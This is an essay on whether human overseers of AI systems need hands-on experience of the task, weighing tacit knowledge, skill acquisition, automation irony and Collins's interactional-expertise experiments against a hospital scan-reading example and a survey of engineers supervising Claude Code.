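# Must the human overseer of an AI system have done the task? Practical experience and supervision from outside

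## What overseeing an AI system involves, and what "having done the task" can mean

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch an AI system at work and step in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for AI systems in high-risk uses. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues explain in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, that the Act requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement leaves open what the competence consists of, and in particular whether people can oversee work they have never done.

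In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hospital that uses an AI system to look for bleeding inside the skull on head scans. The system highlights the suspect region and gives a probability. Two people oversee it. A senior radiologist checks its findings on individual patients, and a clinical safety officer monitors how it performs across all of them. The paper, an oversight framework by twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, does not specify whether the officer can read a scan. This section assumes that the officer has never read one.

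The radiologist can see that the bright patch the system flagged is a harmless calcium deposit, or that the image is blurred because the patient moved in the scanner. Both are known weak points of such systems. She can also compare the finding with the patient's history and earlier scans. The officer cannot do any of this, but he has a dashboard that shows alert rates, processing times, fault reports and how often radiologists overrule the system. He will see if the alert rate jumps in the week after a software update, which the radiologist may well miss.

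Suppose, for example, that the update doubles the share of bleeds the system misses, from 4 in 100 to 8 in 100. A radiologist who meets 25 bleeds a month would see about two misses a month instead of about one, and could easily put that down to bad luck. Across 1,000 bleeds in a large hospital group, the number of misses would rise from 40 to 80. But the officer has that number only because somebody who can read scans looked again and recorded the system's errors, or because patients came back worse. He can get alert rates and processing times without a radiologist's help, but mostly not error counts, so his supervision from outside depends partly on other people's practical skill.

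### The aims of oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, an organisation has to assign the job and train people for it, and a colleague who happens to notice a mistake does not count as an overseer. Oversight succeeds if harm becomes rarer and milder, which a high number of corrections does not show by itself.

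Gaube and colleagues list three ways oversight can reduce harm, in rising order of difficulty. The first is takeover (they call it "handover"), in which a person does the task when the AI system fails or reaches its limits. The second is error detection, in which a person spots bad output and decides whether to override it. The third is joint performance better than either the person or the system could manage alone. The order looks closer to the reverse if the three are ranked by how much of the work the overseer must be able to do, because nobody can take over a task they cannot do.

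Joint performance is easy to underestimate, because it counts the overseer's own mistakes as well as the system's. Suppose the system reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. The overseer flags 30 of those 50, a catch rate of 60 percent, but also overrules 40 of the 950 right answers, a false alarm rate of about 4 percent. The 30 repairs and 40 new errors leave 60 wrong answers, where the system alone had 50. For a plain yes-or-no question such as "is there a bleed?", an overseer with the power to overrule improves on the system only if

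c × e > f × (1 − e)

where e is the share of the system's answers that are wrong, c is the catch rate and f is the false alarm rate. With e at 5 percent and c at 60 percent, f has to stay below about 3.2 percent. If the system improves until it errs on one scan in a hundred, the same overseer must keep false alarms below about 0.6 percent. (The sum treats all errors as equally bad, and a missed bleed is plainly worse than a needless alarm.) Beating the system is also only half of the aim, since the pair has to beat the unaided radiologist too.

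Correcting an output is separate from all three aims. In the framework, it is one of several kinds of intervention. An overseer may also halt the process, flag the case, pass it to someone senior or have the system retrained. An officer who suspects that a report is wrong can intervene well by sending the scan to a radiologist, even though he could not write the correct report himself.

Judging whether the system had the right goal is different again. It includes deciding how many needless alarms the hospital should accept for each extra bleed it catches. A radiologist who has read scans for twenty years will know how much a false alarm burdens her department, but that experience doesn't entitle her to make the trade-off on behalf of the patients. An overseer could also have a perfect catch rate while the system pursued a goal that the hospital should never have set.

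### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four things an overseer needs, including causal power and epistemic access. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button on a factory robot gives the overseer this power, but a button that doesn't work gives only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to recognise a risk and know which action would avert it.

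Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through. A severely sleep-deprived person lacks it, and someone watching a fleet of driverless vehicles may lack it too, if the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Finally, having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risks. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overturns its high rankings of people of colour, and who may still have ample power, knowledge and self-control.

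On this account, an overseer who meets all four conditions to the degree the setting requires is effective, and one who falls short on any of them is not. Causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so Sterz and colleagues can shorten the definition to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. So if a hospital appoints an overseer who has no means of spotting the system's errors, it cannot fairly blame that person for missing them.

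Sterz and colleagues deliberately left competence off the list, because a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, and the other conditions already cover most of that. They include expertise in the overseen task among sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight. They write that overseers "may" need some of it, chiefly for epistemic access. For example, a physician with long experience of diagnosing a disease will know better when a system's diagnosis is wrong. Expertise may sometimes add causal power too. They do not link it to self-control or good intentions, whereas they link training for the overseer's role to all four conditions.

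Practical experience seems to matter only for the knowledge and power it brings, so an overseer who can get those some other way doesn't need it. It can also come with other duties. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the AI system that ranks them, and these two duties can conflict. A radiologist who has a queue to clear, and is supposed to doubt the tool that is clearing it, may be in a similar position.

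### Four meanings of "having done the task"

"Having done the task" can mean at least four things. A doctor may have done it once, during a three-month training post. A radiologist may have done it for years before moving into management. Another radiologist may do it now. And a person may be able to do it today without the AI system's help.

Doing a task now is different from being able to do it unaided, but the two are easy to confuse because before AI they were nearly the same. A radiologist who reads thirty scans a day with the system's highlights already on them does the task now, but she may not do it as well without the highlights. Gaube and colleagues warn that using AI systems may erode the expertise people need to oversee them, because people practise less and lack feedback.

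The four histories matter differently for each aim. For takeover, only the overseer's current ability to do the task unaided matters. Years of past practice give reason to expect that ability but don't guarantee it, and a training post long ago gives little reason to expect it. The safety officer cannot take over, but he can make sure that someone who can is on call.

The experience an overseer needs to detect an error depends on the kind of error. The retired expert can probably still tell calcium from blood, since the anatomy hasn't changed, but she may be worse at anticipating the mistakes of a system introduced after she retired. The doctor with three months' training might catch an obvious mistake but miss a faint bleed. Noticing that alert rates have drifted doesn't seem to require any of the four histories.

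For the overseer and the system to perform well together, she needs to know where it is better than she is. Long experience could help or hurt. It should make her own readings more accurate, but Sterz and colleagues also point to research in which people who were overconfident in their own abilities overruled correct outputs. Someone who currently works beside the system has the best chance of learning when to accept its output, provided she finds out afterwards who was correct.

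To correct a report, an overseer must currently be able to do the task, though perhaps only with the help of the system's draft. Judging the goal may require only a brief experience of the work, or a good account of it from people who do it. These claims are based on reasoning from definitions, and experiments could overturn any of them.

### Tacit knowledge

People who think that doing a task teaches more than a good textbook can usually appeal to tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has not put, or cannot put, into words. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, summed up the idea in *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell."

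Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist can stay upright with no idea how, or with an entirely wrong idea. People also recognise a familiar face without being able to say which features they go by. Polanyi treated medical diagnosis as a similar skill. A student can learn a disease's symptoms from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside by practising under a teacher.

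He explains this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. An expert relies on many small clues while attending to the whole they form. If she focuses on one clue in isolation, it stops working as a clue, much as a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball plays the stroke badly. A radiologist who sees a bleed at a glance may therefore be unable to list the clues she relied on, and a checklist she wrote for the safety officer would leave something out.

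The sociologist Harry Collins thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge more mysterious than it needs to be. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divides it into three kinds, according to why it isn't put into words.

Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken through habit or circumstance, as when someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins came across it in the early 1970s, when he studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) he recalled that everyone who worked from published articles alone failed. The wire from a heavy capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. People who had visited a laboratory with a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, while those who had only a circuit diagram put it on the bench, which made the wire too long.

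Bodily knowledge, which Collins calls somatic, includes a cyclist's sense of balance. Social or "collective" knowledge belongs to a community, and people need some of it to speak a language or ride a bicycle in traffic. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins adds the example of a master baker, arguing that machines can do much of the baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. He holds that people could in principle spell out relational and bodily knowledge, but that nobody can foresee a way to spell out the social kind.

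Thornton (2013) criticises this scheme in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. He doubts that the laser story involves knowledge at all, since the successful builders seem to have copied the short wire without knowing that it mattered. He also objects to the conclusion Collins draws from Polanyi's formula for cycling, in which a rider corrects a lean of angle α at speed v by steering a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human rides by that formula, but a fast enough robot might, and Collins concludes that balance is "not quite so tacit after all." Thornton asks why a robot's abilities should change anything about what the cyclist knows. His view is more useful for oversight, because an overseer who lacks the knowledge gets little help from the fact that someone else could write it down.

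Collins's three kinds of knowledge are still useful in the hospital case. Perhaps every radiologist there knows that one old scanner leaves streaks that the system mistakes for blood. The officer lacks that knowledge only because nobody has told him, and a memo would fix that. The trained eye for a faint bleed is more like the cyclist's balance, which a memo can't teach. Knowing which findings this hospital considers worth waking a neurosurgeon for is social knowledge, and he might absorb it by spending enough time among the people who make that decision. Collins notes that the three kinds feel alike to someone who lacks them and usually come mixed together. A practitioner who insists that "you have to have done it" could therefore mean any of the three, including the kind that a memo could supply.

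### Five views of who can oversee

The strictest view is that only someone who has done the work can judge it. A milder view is that an outsider can learn enough through long conversation with practitioners. Collins calls this interactional expertise, the ability to talk fluently about a field without being able to do its work. Others argue that checking finished work for correctness is often so much easier than producing it that the checker needs less skill than the maker. Some researchers would instead give overseers additional AI systems to help them judge work that they could not judge unaided. Others regard overseeing AI as a separate skill that doing the task does not teach.

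## The case that an overseer must have done the work

The strictest view, that only someone who has done the work can judge it, rests on three premises:

1. Some serious errors show only to someone who knows how the work should go.
2. That knowledge is partly tacit, so no manual or checklist can supply all of it.
3. People gain the tacit part by doing the work.

If all this is true, an overseer who has never done the work will miss those errors. The hospital's safety officer could read every guideline on brain bleeds and still not see the faint bleed that the AI system missed.

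However, the conclusion follows only if doing the work is the *only* way to gain the tacit knowledge. If people can also gain it another way, perhaps by sitting beside a radiologist for a year, the officer might catch the faint bleed after all. That claim about doing is the weakest of the three. We can easily find errors that a newcomer can't see, and Polanyi's examples make it plausible that some of the relevant knowledge stays unspoken, but it is much harder to show that no amount of watching, listening or studying examples would supply it.

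Some people who make this argument conclude that no outsider can oversee an AI system. The premises don't support that conclusion, because they concern only some errors, and an overseer has other things to do besides catching those. The safety officer who notices that alert rates jumped after an update is overseeing the system, even without training in reading scans. To reach the conclusion, they would need the further premise that every overseer must personally be able to catch the errors that only practitioners can see. A hospital that appoints both a radiologist and a safety officer doesn't accept that premise.

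The weak form of the claim is that people who have done the work oversee it better, other things being equal. This requires only that doing the work be the most reliable way to learn it. Researchers can test the claim by counting the errors that each kind of overseer catches, or by comparing bosses who have done the job with those who haven't.

The difference matters when an organisation decides whom to hire. Suppose a radiologist catches 60 percent of a system's errors and a trained outsider catches 45 percent. Two outsiders who check separately would catch about 70 percent if their misses were unrelated (1 − 0.55 × 0.55), more than the radiologist. But if some errors are visible only to practitioners, both outsiders will miss them, and so will a third.

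### Judging as a use of the same skill

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle defended something close to the claim that only people who know the work can see its errors. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he describes a spectator at a chess match who cannot play. The spectator sees the moves as clearly as the chess player in the next seat, but cannot tell a clever move from a stupid one.

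Ryle argues that doing and judging are two uses of one skill. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch uses that knowledge to tie one, to notice another person's clumsy attempt, and to work out from a bad knot what went wrong. Working out what went wrong is close to what an overseer does with a bad report. Ryle concludes that a competent critic of prose, experiments or embroidery "must at least know how to write, experiment or sew."

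Ryle adds that judging takes less of the skill than doing. He writes, "It does not take genius to recognise genius," and notes that a good drama critic may be a mediocre actor. He requires the critic to have some mastery, which need not take a career to acquire. The doctor who spent three months reading scans might qualify, and so might the safety officer if he took lessons. Ryle also notes that a sailor boy can tell a good knot from a bad one without being able to describe how to tie it. An overseer like that would be right to overrule the system but would struggle to justify the decision in writing.

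This is difficult to apply to AI because Ryle assumes that the spectator thinks along the same lines as the performer. That is reasonable for two chess players, but an AI system may reach a correct finding by a route no radiologist would take, and make mistakes no radiologist would make. A radiologist can still see from the scan that the report is wrong, but she is less able to tell from her own skill how the system got there or where it will go wrong next.

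### Expertise as the product of practice

The brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, an applied mathematician and a philosopher at Berkeley, gave the best support for the claim that people learn by doing. In a 1980 report for the US Air Force, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, they argued that a beginner can perform with abstract rules alone, but that nobody gets much better without experience of real cases.

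Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, illustrates the stages with a driver. A novice changes into second gear when the speedometer reaches 10. An advanced beginner also listens for the engine straining, a sound that no list of features captures. A competent driver leaving a highway on a curved ramp considers her speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry she is in, then picks a plan. A proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake. An expert takes her foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

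On Dreyfus's account, rules take learners only as far as competence, and after that they improve only if they make their own choices and take the results to heart. He cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, in which trainees stopped improving if they avoided involvement and risk. An overseer who ticks off a checklist while an AI system makes the choices would presumably stop improving too.

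A proficient person sees what is wrong before knowing what to do about it. That may be enough for an overseer who only has to detect errors and refer cases to someone else, but one who has to take over also needs an expert's knowledge of what to do.

The evidence for the model is weaker than its neat stages suggest. The brothers drew on learners' descriptions, interviews with pilots and instruction manuals, and argued that controlled experiments remove the familiar context on which skill depends. They do cite one experiment, in which 24 people had to work out which items to turn over to check whether a rule held. Only 7 got it right when the items had arbitrary symbols, but 22 did when the items were envelopes and the rule was that sealed letters needed a fivepenny stamp.

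Dreyfus and Dreyfus take this to show how heavily people rely on concrete experience. But the participants only had to *imagine* that they were postal workers. Everyday familiarity with letters and stamps presumably helped them, so the result is better evidence for the value of knowing the material than for the value of having done the job.

The brothers also allow that a chess expert can learn from the "involved study" of positions as well as from playing. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, give the example of burning olive oil. No rule can teach a cook to recognise the smell, so she learns it from experience and from someone pointing it out. But a person standing next to the stove can also smell it without doing the cooking.

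The argument therefore applies more strongly to some tasks than to others. A person who studies a thousand old scans, commits to a diagnosis for each and then learns what the patient had is doing something very like a radiologist's work, even though no patient depends on the answers. A person who watches a thousand operations is not doing anything close to a surgeon's work.

### The copier technicians

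In the mid-1980s Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox, began to study the technicians who repaired the company's photocopiers. Stewart Brand, in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, retells one of the cases Orr recorded. It resembles AI oversight because the copier diagnosed its own faults and displayed a code, and the technicians had to decide whether the diagnosis was right.

The fault lay in a dicorotron, one of four components that managed the electrical fields used in copying. On older machines, a short in a dicorotron could burn out a circuit board. Xerox introduced a better board that survived the short, but the machine then crashed and came back with the code E053. For E053, the manual advised replacing certain parts, but not the dicorotrons. Technicians could spend hours swapping those parts while the machine kept crashing. If they ran it to failure often enough, a second code,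 F066, sometimes appeared. It looked spurious, but the manual's entry for it pointed directly to the dicorotrons.

A senior technician told his colleagues that he and a partner had spent four hours chasing a fault in a copier: "All it was was a bad dicorotron." A supervisor who knew only the manual could have seen that the copier still didn't work after three hours, but found nothing wrong with how the technicians had gone about the repair.

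After the Vietnam War, when the supply of technicians with military training dried up, Xerox decided to hire less experienced people and give them step-by-step procedures. According to Brand, it soon dropped the idea of hiring such people but kept the procedures. The gap between manual and practice extends beyond copiers. *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* (Brown and Duguid, 1991) reports from workplace studies that the way people actually work usually differs fundamentally from the descriptions in manuals and training programmes.

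The case supports the claim that some errors are visible only to people who know the work, but it gives much less support to the other two premises. The technician put the whole lesson into a few sentences, so it was what Collins calls relational knowledge. It was missing from the manual because the people who wrote it had never asked the technicians. His colleagues learned the lesson in a conversation, without spending four hours on a broken copier.

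Orr found that exchanging such "war stories" was the main way technicians kept up with new faults. Xerox researchers later built a database of technicians' tips, called Eureka, and compared 40 French technicians who had it with 40 similar ones who didn't. After two months, the Eureka group's parts costs and service times were both about 10 percent lower. The technicians also taught customers which noises and paper jams to report. All of this could also support the opposing view that outsiders can learn enough by talking to practitioners.

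A defender of the practitioner view would reply that the people who benefited from the stories and the database were nearly all technicians already. The dicorotron story is so dense with jargon that most outsiders would get nothing from it. Orr could follow such stories partly because he had technical training from the military and had taken Xerox's three-week course on the same model. People may need practice before they can learn from talk. The Eureka trial can't settle whether they do, because it compared practitioners with other practitioners. The technicians also told stories only about strange faults, so the stories don't show how often the manual was enough.

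### What automation does to practitioners

Orr's technicians kept their knowledge fresh by continuing to repair copiers, but people who oversee an automated system have often stopped doing the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined how this affects them, mainly in industrial process plants. She observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch for trouble and take over when it comes.

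Taking over requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent a long time monitoring may be a beginner again. He may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own misjudged correction. Since he takes over when something has gone wrong, he probably needs more skill than usual.

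It also requires an understanding of the process, which operators build up through use and feedback and lose if they seldom draw on it. They don't retain classroom teaching without practical exercises. Operators on manual control also keep in mind what the plant is doing at that moment, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. An operator who is monitoring the plant and has to act quickly after an alarm has no time to build up that knowledge.

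The operators who monitored automated plants in Bainbridge's day had once run plants by hand. She reported a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. This makes early success hard to interpret. A hospital may find that its radiologists catch the AI system's mistakes and conclude that its oversight works, when that oversight depends on skills they learned before the system arrived and their successors may lack.

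Bainbridge is less definite about monitoring than about takeover. She asks whether an unskilled operator can monitor, and in *The ironies of human factors* (2025) her answer is that supervisors cannot really be unskilled. But the skill need not come from having run the plant, since in her own text, knowing how a complex process should behave takes "special training or special displays".

Her other objections to monitoring apply to experienced operators and newcomers alike. Nobody can keep watching attentively for a rare event much longer than half an hour. She also calls it "an impossible task" to check, in real time, a computer that decides faster than people do and takes more into account.

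She recommends a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Systems that rarely fail may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

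All this concerns the skill an operator has today. If Bainbridge is right, it isn't enough for an overseer to have done the work in the past. Employers would have to let overseers keep doing some of it, which costs much more than requiring experience when hiring.

### The paradox of supervision

Programmers now face a version of the same problem. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). It also analysed 200,000 transcripts, from February and August of that year, of staff using its programming tool, Claude Code.

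The staff said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work on average, up from 28 percent a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, and staff said they checked much of the rest. Meanwhile, between February and August, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input roughly doubled, from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human turns per transcript fell by a third.

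Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude well requires supervision, and supervision requires the coding skills that may weaken if people rely on Claude too much. One employee worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to work without it. A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way", as a talented junior colleague might, and that only someone with experience would have recognised the problem. A senior engineer mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, and credited that ability to having learned software engineering "the hard way", much as Bainbridge's monitors owed their skills to having done the work themselves.

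Other engineers disagreed. One wasn't worried about losing skills, because trying out ideas more quickly had helped them learn faster. Another admitted that their skills were fading but thought they could get them back, and added, "I just don't need them anymore!" A third said that people who talk of "getting rusty" assume that coding will some day go back to how it was. Some compared the change to earlier ones, such as the move to programming languages that manage memory automatically.

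The second engineer's reply misses the paradox, because someone who doesn't need a skill to write code may still need it to check code. The comparison with programming languages is better. Most programmers no longer understand memory in depth, and software still works. But they could stop checking how memory is handled because the tools that handle it very rarely make mistakes, whereas these engineers were still checking most of what Claude produced. The comparison will become more convincing as AI systems make fewer mistakes.

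The study shows that skilled people had this worry, but not whether it was justified, because nobody measured how many of Claude's errors the experienced engineers caught and the others missed. Non-technical employees were already using Claude Code, about half the time for debugging, but there are no figures on how well their fixes worked. The answers were not anonymous and the staff work for the company that sells Claude, which would more likely have led them to play down their doubts than to invent them. The models they used, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, are now well out of date.

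The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (July 2026), an article that gives its author's views and not the Forum's, extends the worry to expert work in general. In its hypothetical example, a lawyer spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and the question is when she would lose her instinct for spotting a clause that someone has left out on purpose. Only measurements of skill over time could answer that question.

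The article proposes that oversight rules require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system. It also calls for regular practice without AI, as pilots practise without the autopilot, and for more people who can explain AI models to democratic institutions. The people explaining the models would not need to have drafted contracts or read scans, so even this argument leaves some room for outsiders.

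According to the article, organisations should ask whether the human overseer "could still do the job without the AI". This is the right test for an overseer who may have to take over from the AI, because somebody has to read the scans when the hospital's system is down.

Whether overseers could do the job without the AI is a weaker test of whether they will catch errors, as the World Economic Forum article's own figures suggest. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts get about 65 percent right and the leading AI model of 2026 about 94 percent. The experts can plainly do the job without the AI, but one who overruled the model whenever the two disagreed would lower the score from 94 percent to her own 65. The article also cites flight-simulator studies of automation bias, in which error rates reached around 55 percent even though participants could have checked the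 information that would have exposed the mistake. Professional pilots, who could fly without the automation, made such errors too.

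## The case that an outsider can learn enough to judge the work

In ancient Greek democracies, ordinary citizens elected officials and held them to account. In *Politics*, Aristotle sets out the objection that only people who know how to govern should choose and audit officials, just as the best judge of whether a doctor has healed a patient is another doctor.

Aristotle replies that makers are not always the best judges of what they make. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a ship's pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook. He adds that every art has intelligent people who have studied it, and that we trust their judgement as much as the practitioners'. He also thinks that many ordinary judges together can match an expert, because "some understand one part, and some another".

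The house example covers judgements about whether a thing serves its purpose. The occupant knows that the bedroom is cold and the stairs are too steep, but he won't know that a beam is too thin until the ceiling sags. In the hospital, the neurosurgeon who receives the AI system's reports is like the occupant. She can tell whether they are clear and reach her in time, and when she operates she finds out whether there was a bleed. But she learns about a missed bleed only when the patient gets worse, and an overseer is meant to catch it before then.

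The occupant and the pilot also have plenty of experience, though as users rather than makers. In Plato's *Republic*, a flute player knows from experience which flutes play well and tells the flute-maker, who has to take the player's word for it. The hospital's safety officer has neither kind of experience, since he doesn't read scans or treat the patients.

The officer is more like the intelligent person who has studied the art. Aristotle says in *On the Parts of Animals* that an educated listener can judge whether a speaker's method is sound, whether or not the statements are true. An officer with that education might notice that the manufacturer had tested the system on only one brand of scanner, but he couldn't tell whether a particular scan showed a bleed. Adding more officers like him wouldn't help much, because Aristotle's crowd does well only if its members understand different parts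 of the matter.

### Learning the language without doing the work

Collins and his Cardiff University colleague Robert Evans think an outsider can get much further than this. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) starts from an idea drawn from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that a community's understanding of its world comes from its language and practices together. There would be no language of tennis if nobody played. But Collins and Evans argue that an individual can acquire the community's understanding by joining in its talk without taking part in its practices. They call this the separation principle.

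Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, argues that even someone who had been blind and in a wheelchair from birth could, in principle, come to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player, just by talking at length with tennis players. He concedes that missing some experiences in infancy may affect how the brain develops, so the claim is safer for people whose limitations began a little later.

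"Understanding" here means what a person can show in conversation. It does not include physical skills such as returning a serve, which nobody learns by talking. But Collins and Evans hold that an outsider's understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements, which is what an overseer has to do. If they are right, a person can gain the tacit knowledge without doing the work, and the strict practitioner view is wrong about the premise it most depends on.

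Collins learned the language of gravitational-wave physics, the study of faint ripples in space, though he could not do the calculations or help build the apparatus. He learned it through about ten years of intense contact with physicists in the field, going to nearly every conference and workshop and talking physics with them over coffee and dinner. Books and courses can't replace this contact, because they leave out much of what practitioners pass on in conversation.

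Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the fluency that comes from conversation. Practitioners normally have both. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), Collins placed interactional expertise between formal knowledge, which people can state, and bodily skill. Referred expertise is experience from one field that a person applies in another, as when someone who has run a large building project can tell that the schedule for a different one is too optimistic.

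Managers of large science projects seem to rely on both interactional expertise and referred expertise, which is experience carried over from another field. Gary Sanders was project manager of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, and had to direct specialists whose work he didn't do himself. According to Collins and Evans (2017), in *The Bearing of Studies of Expertise and Experience (SEE) on Ethnography*, he said he used interactional expertise to deal with them. But according to an interview in CERN Courier, he had also gained "a lot of good experience doing project work" at the Los Alamos laboratory. His success therefore doesn't show what talk alone can achieve.

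Peer reviewers, who assess other scientists' papers and grant proposals, are a similar case. Collins points out that they have rarely done the exact work they judge. He also sat in on committees at the US National Science Foundation that made technical decisions by talking, with at most a report of the results of calculations and experiments. But most reviewers are practitioners in a neighbouring specialty.

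Sports coaches who never played would be a cleaner test, but Collins and Evans mention them only as an example and give no evidence of how well they coach. Experiments on sports judges are more informative.

### An outsider argues with the director

Collins and Evans reproduce part of an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, that shows an outsider's fluency in use. Drawing on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, Collins claimed that Barish could not build the full-size detectors with confidence without more basic research on noise, the unwanted disturbances that can hide a signal.

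Barish's strong reply was that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already reduced noise to the level LIGO needed, and that the full-size detectors would gain the remaining sensitivity from their longer, 4-kilometre arms.

Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a configuration that the full-size detectors would need to have enough light, and learned that it hadn't. He then asked whether some noise might appear only in that configuration. "Of course," Barish said, but he thought any such noise would require hard engineering work and would not be a fundamental obstacle.

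A hospital would be glad to have an overseer who could ask questions like that. Yet Collins didn't think he had earned a say in the decision. He wrote that "nothing turns on what I think", and that decisions in such specialised science should stay with the scientists who have to act on them.

He allowed for a possible exception when the science affects the public. Suppose that gravitational waves, combined with living near a power line, caused cancer. Scientists tend to play down their remaining doubts after reaching a conclusion, and a fluent outsider might raise those doubts again with the people making public health decisions. Collins and Evans add that this should change how scientists present their uncertainty, but not what they conclude. Overseeing a hospital's AI system is closer to this case than to pure physics, because patients are the ones harmed by an error that specialists have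 decided is too unlikely to worry about.

### The imitation games

Collins and Evans tested interactional expertise by adapting the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence. A judge puts written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to a group and one who is pretending to, and tries to tell which is which.

For the first gravitational-wave game, a physicist in the field wrote seven technical questions. A go-between emailed them to Collins and to another gravitational-wave physicist, so that nobody could see who was answering. Both sets of answers were edited to remove obvious signs of style, then sent to nine more gravitational-wave physicists. All nine knew that Collins had written one of the two sets. Seven said they couldn't tell which, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

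So none of the nine physicists judging the answers identified him. If each judge had independently had a 50% chance of identifying him, all nine would have failed only about once in 500 games (½⁹ = 1/512). But the judgements weren't independent, because all nine read the same answers from the same two people. Careless answers from the real physicist would have misled all of them at once.

Collins and his colleagues also ran small games with other groups. Blind people passed as sighted 86 percent of the time, while sighted people passed as blind only 13 percent of the time. Collins expected this because blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, while most sighted people rarely talk with blind people. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) concluded from the early games that people well versed in a group's language were indistinguishable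 from its practitioners in what they said. This is a strong conclusion to draw from so few participants.

By 2015, Collins was going to about one physics meeting a year, and he wanted to know how far his expertise had faded. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017) describes a more elaborate test with eight new questions. One asked whether physicists could separate two overlapping signals that arrived a second apart, and another how ten times more laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies.

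Nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Their 72 answers were shuffled into a single list. Markers gave each answer between 1 point ("does not know" the physics) and 4 points ("knows" it), so a person's eight answers could earn at most 32 points from each marker. The markers were four other gravitational-wave physicists, two social scientists familiar with Collins's work, two social scientists who weren't, and Collins himself. He later added two physicists from unrelated specialties.

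| Who marked | Gravitational-wave physicists' answers | Other physicists' answers | Social scientists' answers | Collins's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| Other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Physicists from unrelated specialties | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |

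The gravitational-wave physicists gave Collins 25 points, close to the 27 they gave their fellow specialists. They gave the other physicists 19 and the social scientists 17, which average 2.4 and 2.1 points for each of the eight answers. Those averages are poor, because 2 meant "unconvincing" and even a hopeless answer earned 1 point.

The other physicists' low marks are surprising because they worked alongside the specialists. The one who did best had learned about the subject from seminars, popular articles and papers read for peer-review and policy committees. Collins and Evans use peer reviewers as an example of people with interactional expertise, yet this physicist was in the group that scored well below Collins. Reviewing may require less than fluency, or many reviewers may know less than they need to. The group had only three people, too few to tell which explanation is right. Still,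 the result suggests that a hospital shouldn't assume a doctor from another department can judge scans.

For oversight, the marking matters more than the answers because it is closer to an overseer's job. The gravitational-wave physicists gave their colleagues and the social scientists marks that differed by 10 points. The two social scientists who didn't know Collins's work gave both groups 19 and Collins 20. Collins concludes that to the public, "all 'experts' look the same".

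The physicists from unrelated specialties did little better on average, with a gap of 4 points. One of them gave everybody between 17 and 19. The other gave the specialists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. Collins found this result puzzling and thought his writing style might have played a part.

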